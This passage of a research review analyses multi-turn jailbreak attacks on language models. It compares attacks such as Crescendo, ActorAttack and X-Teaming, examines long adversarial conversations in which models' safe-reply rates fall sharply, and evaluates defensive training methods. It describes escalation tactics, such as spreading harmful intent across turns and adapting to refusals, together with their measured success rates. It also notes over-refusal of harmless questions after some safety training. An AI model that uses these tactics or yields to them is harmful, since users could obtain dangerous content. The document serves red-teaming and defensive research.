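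Ha and colleagues found that some of the red-teamers' tactics became more effective when condensed into a single prompt, while those that built on the model's previous reply tended to become less effective.

### What repeated attempts do to a success rate

The best-of-three column shows how an attack can look stronger only because it has more tries. An attack that works 10% of the time succeeds at least once in ten independent tries about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), even though the model is just as likely to refuse each try. If researchers give a multi-turn attacker ten messages and a single-turn attacker one, they should expect a gap between 65% and 10% even if conversation has no effect.

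The calculation assumes that every request is equally hard, but requests that average a 10% success rate can differ widely. If half the requests succeed 20% of the time and the other half never do, about 45% will succeed at least once in ten tries. If one request in ten always succeeds and the rest never do, the figure stays at 10%. The condensed prompts are closer to the second case. On Llama 3 70B, three independent tries at the measured rates should have produced at least one success 94% of the time, but they did so only 70.6% of the time, because mostly the same conversations worked in each try.

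Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured the effect of repetition without an attack by sending 50 unchanged harmful requests to Llama 2 7B. With one answer per request, a Qwen3 model applying the StrongREJECT criteria found no successes. With 100 answers per request, at a common default setting for randomness, it found at least one success for 50% of the requests. If every request were equally likely to succeed, a success rate of 0.7% per answer would produce that result.

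The evidence has weak points. An informal manual check put the figure nearer 42%, while a cruder check that counted any answer without a refusal phrase gave 100%, partly because it included incoherent text. Llama 2 7B is also a small model from 2023. But its score of 0% on one try would have suggested that it always refused, and the later failures involved no conversation, long context or disguise.

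Nguyen and colleagues also found that the ranking of two attacks can depend on how many tries each gets. On Vicuna 7B, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 answers from the model, while a fixed prompt built around a fictional scenario succeeded on 32% with one answer. When each attack could collect at most five answers, the rewriting attack fell to 16% and the fixed prompt rose to 66%. The lower limit also cut the rewriting attack from five starting points to one, so the researchers do not attribute the whole reversal to the number of answers.

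### Two studies that favour several turns

Reddy, Zagula and Saban (2025) report the clearest advantage for multi-turn attacks in *AutoAdv*. Their attacker is a language model, Grok-3-mini, that rewrites a harmful request, reads the target's answer and, if the attack has failed, writes a new message. Against Llama 3.1 8B, it succeeded on 35% of requests in one turn and 86% within five. Reddy and colleagues conclude that extended interaction weakens the model's defences.

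In this comparison, the one-turn attacker gets one try, while the five-turn attacker gets up to five and sees why each attempt failed. The conversation stops at the first success. Five independent tries, each with a 35% chance of success, would succeed at least once 88% of the time, slightly more than the 86% that Reddy and colleagues measured. Extra attempts could therefore explain the whole gain, but only if the tries were independent.

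In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent several collections of multi-turn attacks to each model up to ten times, which shows how much repetition achieves in practice. One collection consists of the conversations by Li and colleagues' red-teamers. For that collection, the table compares the measured success rates, as judged by Llama Guard, with the rates expected if the tries were independent.

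| Model | One try | Five tries, if independent | Five tries, measured | Ten tries, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B (distilled) | 29% | 82% | 53% | 61% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 40% | 92% | 50% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 97% | 72% | 78% |

Repetition helped in every case, by 10 to 23 points over five tries, but much less than the formula predicts. Sending the same messages again mostly succeeds on requests that were already easy. The 51-point gain in *AutoAdv* is far larger, which suggests that its attacker benefited from changing its wording as well as from extra tries. This doesn't show that the conversation helped, because the attacker might have done as well by reading each refusal and sending its next version in a new chat. Reddy and colleagues did not test that.

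Song and colleagues compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks. Their benchmark contains 10,389 scripted attacks of two to six turns, written by models they repeatedly fine-tuned on successful attacks. They used a different tool, ADV-LLM, to write single-turn prompts for the same harmful goals. The multi-turn attacks succeeded more often, and the gap grew with the number of turns.

This design is fairer than that of *AutoAdv* because both sides had one try and the scripts were fixed in advance, so neither attacker saw the model's replies. But the attacks were not matched in quality. Song and colleagues kept a multi-turn attack only if it had succeeded in at least three-quarters of their tests on several models, and they describe no similar selection for the single prompts. They also report that six turns raised success by up to 44.8% in the five categories of harm where single prompts had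 done worst. Choosing those categories exaggerates the gain, because some of their single-prompt scores will have been low by chance.

In a smaller test that avoids the selection, the researchers had their fine-tuned models turn each of 50 harmful requests, all new to the benchmark, into longer attacks.

| Model | Original single prompt | 2 to 6 turns | 7 to 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B (distilled) | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
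| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

The advantage of the longer attacks shrinks to between 3 and 13 points, even though they came from models trained to succeed and the single prompts here were plain requests. With 50 requests, 8% is four successes, so the smaller gaps could easily be noise. Adding turns beyond six raised success slightly on two models and lowered it on Llama. If extra turns alone made models less likely to refuse, the longest attacks should have done best on every model, but they also strayed somewhat further from the original request, which may have made them less effective.

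### Multi-turn attacks on an equal budget

The researchers behind *MT-JailBench* held the conditions fixed and compared five multi-turn attacks, including Crescendo, on 159 harmful behaviours from HarmBench. They ran each attack with its original settings, which allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target, and again with at most ten exchanges, three retries per turn and no fresh starts. They also rescored the answers, counting a success only if three different judges agreed. These are the results for GPT-5:

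| Attack | Original budget, own judge | Equal budget, own judge | Equal budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |

Once budgets and judges were equal, Crescendo moved from last place to second, and it came first on GPT-4o and two Llama 3 models. Attacks that restart with a new plan or keep backtracking after a failure lost the most from the smaller budget. Foot-in-the-Door barely depended on its budget but lost almost all of its score when the other judges had to agree, so its high original score mostly reflected a lenient judge.

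Under fixed conditions, the researchers replaced one part of Crescendo at a time with the equivalent part from another attack. Replacing the part that writes the messages had the largest effect, and every substitute substantially lowered the success rate. Replacing the rules for rewording a refused message, or for deciding whether to continue, retry or stop, had moderate effects. The two strongest message-writers, Crescendo's and X-Teaming's, write each message after seeing the model's last reply, while the other three plan their messages beforehand. The researchers suggest that this explains the difference in success rates. That is reasonable, but the message-writers also differ in other ways, and a part designed for one attack may work poorly in another.

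Another experiment tested whether an attacker needs many different plans. X-Teaming prepares a list of strategies and uses a new one in each run, while Crescendo repeats one general strategy and relies on randomness to vary the messages. Crescendo's message-writer reached a high success rate within the first few runs, and X-Teaming's caught up later. Repeating one good strategy therefore worked about as well as switching to a new one each time.

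Finally, the researchers combined Crescendo's message-writer with X-Teaming's rules for retrying and tested the result on 21 models under a fixed budget. It succeeded on 99% of the behaviours with Ministral 3 8B and on 18% with Claude Haiku 4.5. Since the attack and budget were the same, one can infer little about the outcome from the number of turns without knowing how the developer trained and protected the model. Some of the commercial systems may also have had separate safeguards, and the test can't distinguish their effects from the model's own refusals.

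*MT-JailBench* shows why one multi-turn attack works better than another, but it has no single-prompt attacks for comparison, so it can't show whether using several turns makes any of them more effective.

### Turns, adaptation and attempts

The experiments that best match the wording across the two formats, by Gibbs and colleagues and by Ha and colleagues, found small differences that sometimes favored one prompt and sometimes several turns. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a second or fifth turn takes a model outside its safety training. Conversations worked modestly better on some models, so turns may contribute a little, but they do not look like the main reason multi-turn attacks succeed.

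Extra attempts clearly raise measured success, and adaptation probably does too. The evidence for adaptation is less direct. It rests on the size of the gain in *AutoAdv* and on the success of the message-writers in *MT-JailBench* that respond to the model. Neither extra attempts nor adaptation requires a conversation with the target, since an attack such as PAIR can adapt through single prompts. The search-budget explanation is therefore the strongest of the five for attacks of this length, but it is incomplete. The controlled tests in *SoK* found that deliberately spreading the harmful intent mattered more than the number of queries, and Crescendo kept its success when its budget shrank.

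To separate these causes better than any of the above, an experiment could have one attacker model send up to ten messages per request, either in one continuing conversation or in a new chat each time. The attacker would read every reply in both conditions, so any difference in success would come from the conversation itself. A third condition, with new chats and no access to the replies, would measure how much adapting to the replies helps beyond repeated attempts.

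All of these comparisons used short exchanges. The longest attacks in *MultiBreak* had ten turns, so the results don't show whether failure rates rise within a conversation of a hundred messages.

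## Persistent pressure over a hundred messages

Most jailbreak tools stop once they succeed, so their results can't show how a model behaves afterwards. Salmani and Lewis let conversations run to about a hundred messages and scored every reply, including those after the model first complied.

### Three models against copies of themselves

The study tested three chat models that anyone can download: GPT-OSS-20B from OpenAI, Llama 3.2 3B from Meta and Gemma 4 26B from Google. Each model received two harmful opening requests, one for medical advice that should come from a professional and one about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played the user, with instructions to keep pursuing the original goal, so neither side was more capable than the other. The safety classifier Llama Guard 4 labelled each reply safe or unsafe. Depth counts messages from both sides, so depth 101 is the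 model's fifty-first reply.

For short conversations, the researchers generated two versions of every message, so each opening request branched into 2,048 conversations by depth 11. They did this ten times for each model and request. Branching would produce more than 10^30 conversations by depth 101, so for the long test they sampled 2,500 unbranched conversations per model and request. The table gives the share of replies that Llama Guard labelled safe.

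| Model | Request | First reply | Depth 11 (sixth reply) | Depth 101 (51st reply) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The share of safe replies was 85% to 100% at the first reply, 38% to 61% at depth 11, and 15% to 44% at depth 101. The decline began around depth 3 or 4, about the model's second or third reply, and later slowed. Averaged over the six rows, the safe share fell 47 percentage points over the five replies after the first and 19 points over the next 45.

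Most of the damage therefore happened while the conversations were still short. If a message averaged 300 tokens, the context would be about 3,000 tokens long at depth 11 and about 30,000 at depth 101. If safety training stopped working beyond some number of tokens, most of the damage would have to occur within the first 3,000 tokens, with little more over the next 27,000.

The figures for first replies are the least certain. Each comes from only 20 replies, two from each of ten trees, so 85% means 17 safe replies out of 20. Even a model that gave safe first replies 86% of the time would score 20 out of 20 about once in twenty tests. The table for long conversations repeats the six first-reply figures, so the researchers probably took them from the trees. But this uncertainty is too small to explain the later declines.

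The choice of requests matters more. Medical advice scored lower than weapons at every depth beyond the first reply, and it is the topic where a classifier is worst at separating a helpful answer from an unsafe one. The researchers acknowledge that, with only two requests, the study can show that this kind of decline happens but not how common it is.

### Repeated exposure and a rising failure rate

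A long conversation is more likely to contain an unsafe reply than a short one, even if the model doesn't become less safe as the conversation goes on. If each reply has a 5% chance of being unsafe, regardless of what came before, the chance of at least one unsafe reply is 40% in a conversation with ten replies and 92% in one with fifty.

A test of whether a conversation ever went wrong mixes this effect with any real weakening. Salmani and Lewis instead measured the share of safe replies at each depth separately. For the model in the example, that share would be 95% at depths 1, 11 and 101. In their data, the share fell by more than half in every row, so later replies really were less safe. They also continued conversations after an unsafe reply, so losing conversations that had already failed does not distort the later figures.

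The falling share of safe replies doesn't show whether the model's resistance weakened steadily or the model simply tended not to recover after a lapse. Suppose a safe reply is followed by an unsafe one 14% of the time, and an unsafe reply is followed by a safe one 9% of the time, with the same chances throughout the conversation. If the first reply is safe, the share of safe replies falls to 56% by the sixth reply and then levels off at about 39%, close to GPT-OSS-20B's figures on weapons of 55% and 38%.

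Two adjustable numbers can match almost any two measurements, so this agreement is no evidence that the model worked that way. It does show that a steep fall followed by a slow one can happen without length having any effect of its own. But in the long conversations that Salmani and Lewis plotted separately for each side, the model's safety fell further near the end, which counts against this simple account because constant chances would have produced a flat line.

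Researchers could settle this by taking only the conversations in which every reply so far had been safe and checking whether the next reply is more likely to be unsafe as the conversation gets longer. If that risk stays constant, early lapses account for most of the decline in safety over long conversations. Salmani and Lewis recommend that future evaluations report the time to the first unsafe reply and how often models recover after partly complying, which would provide the data for this test.

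### Why the decline isn't evidence for length alone

Salmani and Lewis do not claim that length caused the decline, because many other factors build up as a conversation gets longer. An unsafe reply stays in the context, where it may make another one more likely. The simulated user also never drops the subject, so the model faces the same harmful goal at message 100 as at message 1.

The researchers considered one rival explanation, that the user became more openly harmful over time. Llama Guard's labels suggested the opposite, because the share of user messages it labeled safe generally rose. After depth 30 to 40, that share stayed near or above 50% for much of the conversation, while the model's share of safe replies kept falling. The researchers infer that the model was responding to the conversation's history as well as to the latest message.

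They acknowledge a weakness in that inference. As in Crescendo, a message can look harmless and still pursue the harmful goal. Once a model has begun to comply, the user does not need to restate the goal, so milder messages could result from the model's compliance and still be enough to keep it going.

The judge could also have contributed to the decline, since it may be harsher on a reply that follows a long hostile exchange. Salmani and Lewis mention comparing verdicts on the whole conversation with verdicts on single turns, but give no figures. They also did not test whether the models could still do ordinary tasks after a hundred messages.

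The missing control is a conversation in which the model chats about unrelated, harmless subjects for fifty exchanges and then receives the study's opening request. If the share of safe replies dropped to between 15% and 44%, length would be a sufficient cause. If it stayed between 85% and 100%, the user's pressure or the model's own concessions must have caused the decline in the study. Another version could keep the persistent user but replace each unsafe reply with a refusal before the conversation continues, to separate the effects of the two.

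The experiments with harmless padding come closest to this control. Fu and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, and Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 3B. Both models seldom gave harmful answers to plainly worded requests, even with 64,000 or more tokens of filler. The conversations in Salmani and Lewis were probably shorter, but by the end 56% to 78% of the same two models' replies were unsafe. The comparison is rough because the requests and judges differed, and GPT-OSS-20B may have missed some of the requests. The padding was also a single block of text with no turns, so these experiments can't rule out an effect of the number of exchanges.

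### Ten rounds against stronger models

A smaller experiment on more capable models found almost no sign of gradual weakening. In *ADVERSA*, independent researcher Owiredu-Ashley (2026) set an automated attacker against Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The attacker pursued five harmful goals with each model, each in a separate conversation of up to ten rounds, for 15 conversations in all. It received the model's replies but not their scores.

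The same three models were also the judges. Each scored every reply from 1 (a flat refusal) to 5 (a complete and usable answer). A conversation ended and counted as a jailbreak when at least two judges scored a reply 4 or higher.

Four of the 15 conversations ended that way. Three did so in the first round, before the attacker applied any pressure, and the fourth in the second round, after the attacker reframed a refused request. The other eleven ran for all ten rounds. Their scores varied at first and then settled at 1 or 2 by rounds 6 to 10, so if anything the models became firmer. Ten rounds contain more replies than the six in which the open models in Salmani and Lewis lost most of their safety.

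The early timing of the jailbreaks is weaker evidence of resistance than it looks, because a conversation ended as soon as it was jailbroken. If a quarter of the conversations had an 80% chance of being jailbroken in each round and the rest had none, the first round would break 20% of all conversations, the second 5% of those remaining and the third 1%. The rate would fall because the vulnerable conversations had dropped out, even though no model had become more resistant. The levelling off of scores within the surviving conversations is better evidence, since the same conversations supply the early and late scores.

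Owiredu-Ashley acknowledges that one conversation per goal and model is too little for firm conclusions. Claude was jailbroken twice and the other models once each, a difference of one conversation. The two studies also used different thresholds for counting a jailbreak. An answer containing general but unusable information scored 3 in *ADVERSA* and didn't count as a jailbreak, while Llama Guard may have labelled similar answers unsafe.

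All three judges agreed on every jailbreak, and they disagreed mostly over whether a refusal deserved a 1 or a 2. In several other rounds, a single judge's score would have produced a false alarm or a miss, which the median of the three corrected. The judges read only the latest reply, so a hostile conversation could not affect their verdicts as it might have affected Llama Guard's. But each model judged its own replies as well as the others', and 15 conversations were too few to show whether that made it lenient.

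### An attacker that lost track of its goal

The attacker in *ADVERSA* is also relevant to the length question, because it was fine-tuned on what Owiredu-Ashley describes as single-turn attacks and then used in conversations. He fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on 10,724 of these examples because ordinary chat models often refuse to write attacks. In preliminary tests, GPT-4 refused about 85% of such requests.

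Early trials ran for 30 turns. After about 15, the attacker began to abandon its goal and adopt the polite tone of the model it was attacking. By turns 20 to 30, it was thanking the other model for its insights, and its messages no longer contained any attack. Owiredu-Ashley calls this *attacker drift*. In response, he cut the conversations to ten turns and instructed the attacker not to copy the other model's tone.

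This looks like the length explanation applied to the attacker. Fine-tuning on single exchanges taught a behaviour, and the behaviour disappeared in long conversations. But, as with refusal, length may not be the cause. The context was also filling up with courteous, cooperative text, which Owiredu-Ashley suggests pulled the attacker toward the same style. A long conversation with a rude opponent might not have had that effect. He also noticed this during development and did not measure it in an experiment. The training may not have been purely single-turn either, since the paper lists a generator of multi-turn exchanges among its sources of training data.

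Attacker drift complicates the main result, since models would appear to become firmer if the attacker grew weaker. The ten-round limit reduced that risk but did not remove it. The attacker also refused in three rounds, all against Gemini. Owiredu-Ashley warns that this may make Gemini look safer than it is, and counts the loss as three of ten possible attack turns. But by his averages, Gemini's five conversations lasted 41 rounds in total, so the share lost was much smaller.

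The simulated user in the hundred-message conversations was also a chat model, and it may have drifted in a similar way, since a larger share of its messages looked safe as the conversations went on. If so, the models kept giving unsafe replies to a user who was pressing them less. That would strengthen the case that the earlier exchange mattered, but would not show whether its content or its length was responsible.

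### What OpenAI has measured

In its August 2025 statement, OpenAI gave an example of how safeguards can fail in a long conversation. ChatGPT may correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period, it may give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. The example describes a change in behaviour. Without a count of conversations, though, it doesn't show whether the risk of failure rises as a conversation goes on or whether a small, constant risk eventually produces a bad reply.

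Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave a first measurement. The company assembled long conversations from realistic scenarios, choosing ones likely to go wrong, and estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable on them. It also compared versions of GPT-5 on long conversations in which users asked for instructions for self-harm or suicide. The October version was safer than the August one, and its safety declined less as conversations grew longer. Aigazine, an AI news site, describes OpenAI's chart of the results as showing a gradual decline for the August version and a nearly flat line close to 100% for the October one.

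If that description is right, both versions faced the same kind of test, and a decline with length that disappeared within two months can't be an unavoidable property of long contexts. OpenAI does not say which change removed the decline. It had retrained the model to recognise distress better in general, so the improvement doesn't show that earlier safety training had been too short.

The 95% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts conversations or replies. If 95% of conversations contained no bad reply, the model was very reliable. If 95% of replies were acceptable, a conversation with fifty replies could still have a 92% chance of containing a bad one. The figure also can't be compared with the 91% that the same model scored on a general set of difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, because the long conversations were a different set.

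By May 2026, OpenAI had reported that an update improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases involving danger to others. It gave no starting rates, and a 50% relative improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

This update targeted risk that emerges gradually, which has more to do with intent being spread out than with length. It also introduced *safety summaries*, short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into another. A person may reveal an intention in one chat and ask an innocent-looking question in the next, so a model can fail to connect the two even in a very short context.

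### Whole-conversation tests in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July 2026, reports safety results for both single messages and whole conversations. To test conversations, policy experts describe a user's personality, goals and tactics, and an older Claude model plays that user. Anthropic then measures the share of conversations in which the tested model behaved appropriately throughout.

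The table shows results for Claude Opus 5. The first two columns of figures are for the model alone, and the last is for Anthropic's Claude.ai chat service, which adds standing instructions.

| Subject | Single messages, model alone | Whole conversations, model alone | Whole conversations, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.3% | 69% (±9) | 90% (±9) |
| Child safety | 100% | 86% (±4) | 99% (±2) |
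| Election integrity | 100% | 91% (±4) | 91% (±5) |

Some of the drop from the first column to the second comes from repeated exposure rather than weakening, because one bad reply is enough to fail a conversation. On suicide and self-harm, the model failed 0.72% of single messages. If that rate stayed constant, 93% of ten-reply conversations would pass, and it would take about 51 replies for the pass rate to fall to 69%. Unless the test conversations were that long, something else lowered the score as well.

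A simulated user with a plan and tactics is harder to handle than a single message, which probably explains part of the difference in scores. The criteria also changed, from whether an answer was harmless to whether the model behaved appropriately under that subject's rubric. Anthropic warns against comparing conversation scores across subjects for this reason. It also updates its tests between system cards, so scores from different cards can't be compared.

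Anthropic's reviewers read the conversations as well as scoring them, and intent spread across turns explains their observations better than length does. In the child-safety tests, Claude Opus 5 was too willing to accept a benign explanation for a request, especially in multi-turn conversations, but it refused when bad intent became clearer in later turns. If length alone had weakened its refusals, it would have been less likely to refuse in those later turns.

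In the Claude.ai column, standing instructions raised the score on child safety from 86% to 99% and on suicide and self-harm from 69% to 90%, but made no difference on elections. With the right instructions, the model could therefore often behave well in conversations of this length, much as Claude 2.0 went back to refusing many-shot prompts when Anthropic added warnings to them.

The election tests come closest to varying length. Anthropic wrote twelve scenarios in which a simulated user gradually escalates, and ran each ten times with different users and conversation lengths, for a total of 120 conversations, but it reports only a single pass rate. A breakdown by length, with the share of acceptable replies at each turn, would show whether the model failed more often late in a conversation or merely had more chances to fail in longer conversations.

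### Outside tests of long conversations

Independent testers have begun to check these products, though none has yet published results by conversation length. In October 2026, Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, tested OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for teenagers. According to Business Today's *ChatGPT for teens may not be as safe as parents think*, testers could talk about suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating for up to an hour. Across the mental-health conditions they tested, ChatGPT failed to refer testers to crisis support in more than one in four cases where the group considered a referral necessary.

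The group did not compare the start of a conversation with its end, so these misses could have come at any point. Alerts to parents even appeared to work better on accounts with more history. New accounts triggered none during the conversations, while much older accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations did. According to KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026), OpenAI disputes the method, particularly for the alerts, and told NPR that the link between a teenager's account and a parent's takes several hours to become active. The difference may therefore reflect that delay rather than the accumulated history.

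## Safety training on single exchanges and on whole conversations

If safety training is limited by length, training on whole conversations should prevent multi-turn jailbreaks, but making better use of single exchanges in training should not. Researchers have now tried both. Training on conversations resembles fine-tuning against many-shot prompts, which protected a small model at the lengths the training covered.

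Testing on conversations no longer than those in training can't show whether safety extends to longer ones. If the test attacks come from the same source as the training dialogues, a model that passes may only have learned to recognise one style of attack.

### The drop from single prompts to conversations

*SaFeR-Steer*, an April 2026 study of models that read images as well as text, measured how well safety learned from single questions carries over to conversations. The study applied six existing safety methods, all of which train on single questions about an image, to the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL. It tested the resulting models on five sets of single questions and on STEER-Bench, its own collection of 3,227 dialogues of up to ten turns. The table gives the share of cases that passed the safety evaluation for the original models, the three strongest of the six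 methods, and the study's own method, which trains on conversations.

| Training | 3B, single questions | 3B, conversations | 7B, single questions | 7B, conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 48.3% | 12.6% | 56.2% | 24.7% |
| TIS | 73.2% | 26.9% | 82.5% | 36.7% |
| SPA-VL | 73.5% | 23.8% | 77.1% | 37.3% |
| SaFeR-VLM | 72.0% | 32.4% | 74.5% | 55.2% |
| SaFeR-Steer | 81.8% | 55.6% | 87.9% | 64.9% |

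The researchers conclude that safety learned from single questions collapses in conversation. But the original models also scored far lower on conversations, and the single-answer and conversation scores use different pass rules. A judge model rated each answer from −3 to 3 for safety. To pass, a single answer must score 3, while a conversation must average at least 2.8 for safety over all its turns and also meet a cut-off of 2.5 for helpfulness.

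The conversation rule is much stricter. If a model scores 3 on 73% of single questions and does equally well on each turn of a six-turn conversation, it averages at least 2.8 only when it scores 3 on every turn, or 3 on five turns and 2 on the other. That happens in 15% to 49% of conversations, depending on how many of its weaker answers score 2. The 26.9% for TIS is within that range, so the stricter rule alone could account for the drop. STEER-Bench dialogues are less uniform than this, because they open with safe messages and introduce the risk later.

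A conversation can also fail without containing anything harmful. On the study's scale, a bare refusal scores 0, and a correct refusal that lectures the user scores 2.

SaFeR-VLM's results are also hard to reconcile with a collapse. On the 7B model, this single-question method gained 18 points on single questions and 31 on conversations. It did better on conversations than the same model fine-tuned only on multi-turn dialogues, which reached 50.3%. Safety learned from single questions can therefore carry over to conversations, although it carried over poorly with most of the six methods.

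### Training on escalating conversations

The team's own training has three stages:

1. A language model turns single questions about images into sequences of user messages. Some are harmless, some disguise a harmful aim, and some are openly adversarial.
2. One model plays the user and adapts each message to the conversation so far, while a second model writes the replies. The researchers keep 12,934 dialogues that are safe on every turn and helpful on average, and fine-tune on them.
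3. The model then goes through reinforcement learning on 2,000 further dialogues. A tutor model scores each reply and writes the next attack in response to it.

The reward for a whole dialogue is

R = λ · (lowest score of any turn) + (1 − λ) · (average score)

where λ lies between 0 and 1. With the average alone, nine good replies could hide a bad one.

To isolate the effect of the training data, the researchers also trained the 3B model on single-turn data with the same methods. These are its pass rates on STEER-Bench:

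| Training data | Fine-tuning only | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Single turns | 21.8% | 17.1% |
| Conversations | 41.6% | 55.5% |

The same pass rule applies to all four models, so it can't explain the difference. Conversations were much better training material for this test. A version without the tutor's adapted attacks still reached 51.1%, so most of the benefit didn't depend on the adaptive tutor.

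The comparison doesn't separate length from content, however. The multi-turn data contain gradual escalation and disguised aims as well as more turns, and the study has no control group of equally long dialogues in which a single message makes the harmful request plainly. The researchers acknowledge that their test couples longer interaction with progressively stronger attacks. Training and test dialogues also came from the same pipeline, shared some sources, and ran from 1 to 10 turns, with averages between 6.2 and 7.3. The result therefore shows that a model can learn to handle this kind of conversation at these lengths.

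The researchers also measured when conversations first went wrong. They counted the first reply scoring below 2 as a failure and estimated the share of dialogues still free of failure after turn t as

S(t) = Π (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ)

where nᵢ is the number of dialogues without a failure before turn i, and dᵢ is the number that fail at that turn. The product runs over all turns up to t.

| Model | No failure through turn 8 | Any unsafe reply | Failure on the final turn |
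|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, original | 6.0% | 82.1% | 55.7% |
| 3B, after SaFeR-Steer | 67.7% | 32.2% | 2.6% |
| 7B, original | 12.9% | 67.9% | 44.3% |
| 7B, after SaFeR-Steer | 71.2% | 28.2% | 3.4% |

If the risk were the same at every turn, the first column would correspond to a drop in the failure rate per turn from about 30% to 5% after training for the 3B model, and from about 23% to 4% for the 7B model. The improvement holds even when curt refusals don't count as failures. When the researchers counted only replies with negative scores, which are reserved for harmful content, the share of dialogues surviving ten turns rose from 9% to 80%.

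The researchers describe the training as moving failures to later turns. Any reduction in the failure rate does that, even an equal one at every turn, so the delay isn't separate evidence that the model got better at late turns in particular. The last two columns show that after training, roughly three dialogues in ten contained an unsafe reply, but only about one in thirty or forty ended with a failure. Unless the two measures use very different cut-offs, the trained models usually recovered after an unsafe reply.

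An outside benchmark called SafeMT gives results by dialogue length. The attack success rates for the 3B model are:

| Turns in the dialogue | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.6% | 41.9% | 38.4% | 33.5% |
| After SaFeR-Steer | 6.2% | 16.7% | 17.7% | 20.8% |

The training also worked on dialogues from another source, which the STEER-Bench results couldn't show. It cut the attack success rate by about three-quarters at two turns but by only 38% at eight, even though almost half of the fine-tuning dialogues had seven turns or more. If refusal simply worked at every length the training covers, the reductions should have been more similar.

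Limited training length could still explain a gradual weakening of safety in longer conversations. Early replies receive far more training than late ones, because a ten-turn dialogue also trains the model on its second reply. Harder attacks in later turns are another possible explanation. SafeMT stops at eight turns, within the trained range, so an experiment with dialogues of twenty or thirty turns is still needed to separate the two explanations.

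### Dialogues from one family of attacks

SafeMTData, a set of 1,680 text dialogues with safe replies, comes from the same paper as ActorAttack, an automated multi-turn attack. *X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used the set to compare several ways of defending three small chat models. Plain fine-tuning on SafeMTData cut ActorAttack's success rate against Llama 3 8B from 58.5% to 19.5%, and Crescendo's from 34% to 8%.

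It also raised the model's average refusal rate on four sets of harmless questions that sound dangerous from 9% to 37%, and lowered its score on a coding test from 59% to 54%. Lu and colleagues attribute the lower attack success rates to the model refusing indiscriminately.

X-Boundary keeps the training goals of circuit breakers and adds one. It makes the representations of refusals point at right angles to those of *borderline* questions, which mention a dangerous subject but are harmless. Without this goal, the model may treat a question about a drug's health effects like a request to make the drug.

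Lu and colleagues added the components one at a time for Qwen2.5 7B, which shows what the conversations contributed. RedQueen, the third attack in the table, hides a harmful aim in a multi-turn scenario. The last column gives the average across the four sets of harmless questions.

| Training | ActorAttack | RedQueen | Crescendo | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 39.5% | 62% | 8% |
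| Circuit breaking on single exchanges | 63% | 11.5% | 30% | 12% |
| The same, with multi-turn data added | 15.5% | 5.5% | 12% | 31% |
| Full X-Boundary | 17.5% | 7.5% | 16% | 12% |

Safety training on single exchanges alone halved Crescendo's success rate and cut RedQueen's by more than two-thirds. It achieved about 64% of the total reduction for Crescendo and 82% for RedQueen, but only 21% for ActorAttack. The conversations therefore mattered most against ActorAttack, which shares their source, and much less against the other two. If the model had needed practice with multiple turns, the conversations should have helped more evenly across the three attacks.

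Training on single exchanges had a larger effect on Crescendo than Bullwinkel and colleagues found for circuit breakers on Llama 3 8B. The models and the versions of the attack differed, so neither figure is a general measure of transfer.

X-Boundary then removed most of the extra refusals, while protection fell by only two to four points. The model's scores on general knowledge, mathematics and coding stayed within a point of the original's. The benefit was smaller on two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, where ActorAttack still succeeded 34% and 43.5% of the time.

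*Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, May 2026) allows a wider comparison of attack families. The paper is mainly about an attack, but it also uses what the attack reveals to build training data. He, Wen and colleagues remove one earlier turn at a time from a successful attack and check whether the final answer is still harmful. If it isn't, the attack depended on that turn, which they call a *latent-risk* turn. They then write different safe replies for the latent-risk turns and for the final, openly harmful one, and train on pairs of better and worse replies.

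They compared this with training on SafeMTData and on MUSE-D, a defence from the paper that introduced the MUSE-A attack. All the models started as Qwen2.5 7B. The last three columns cover single prompts that disguise a harmful request, plain harmful requests, and school mathematics.

| Training data | ActorAttack | MUSE-A | He and colleagues' attack | Disguised single prompts | Plain requests | Mathematics |
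|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2% | 51.6% | 87.8% | 36.4% | 3.9% | 86.5% |
| SafeMTData | 3.1% | 9.4% | 28.3% | 41.8% | 9.0% | 81.0% |
| MUSE-D | 30.8% | 6.3% | 50.9% | 13.4% | 0.2% | 82.5% |
| Turn-aware data | 15.7% | 1.9% | 9.4% | 7.7% | 0% | 84.5% |

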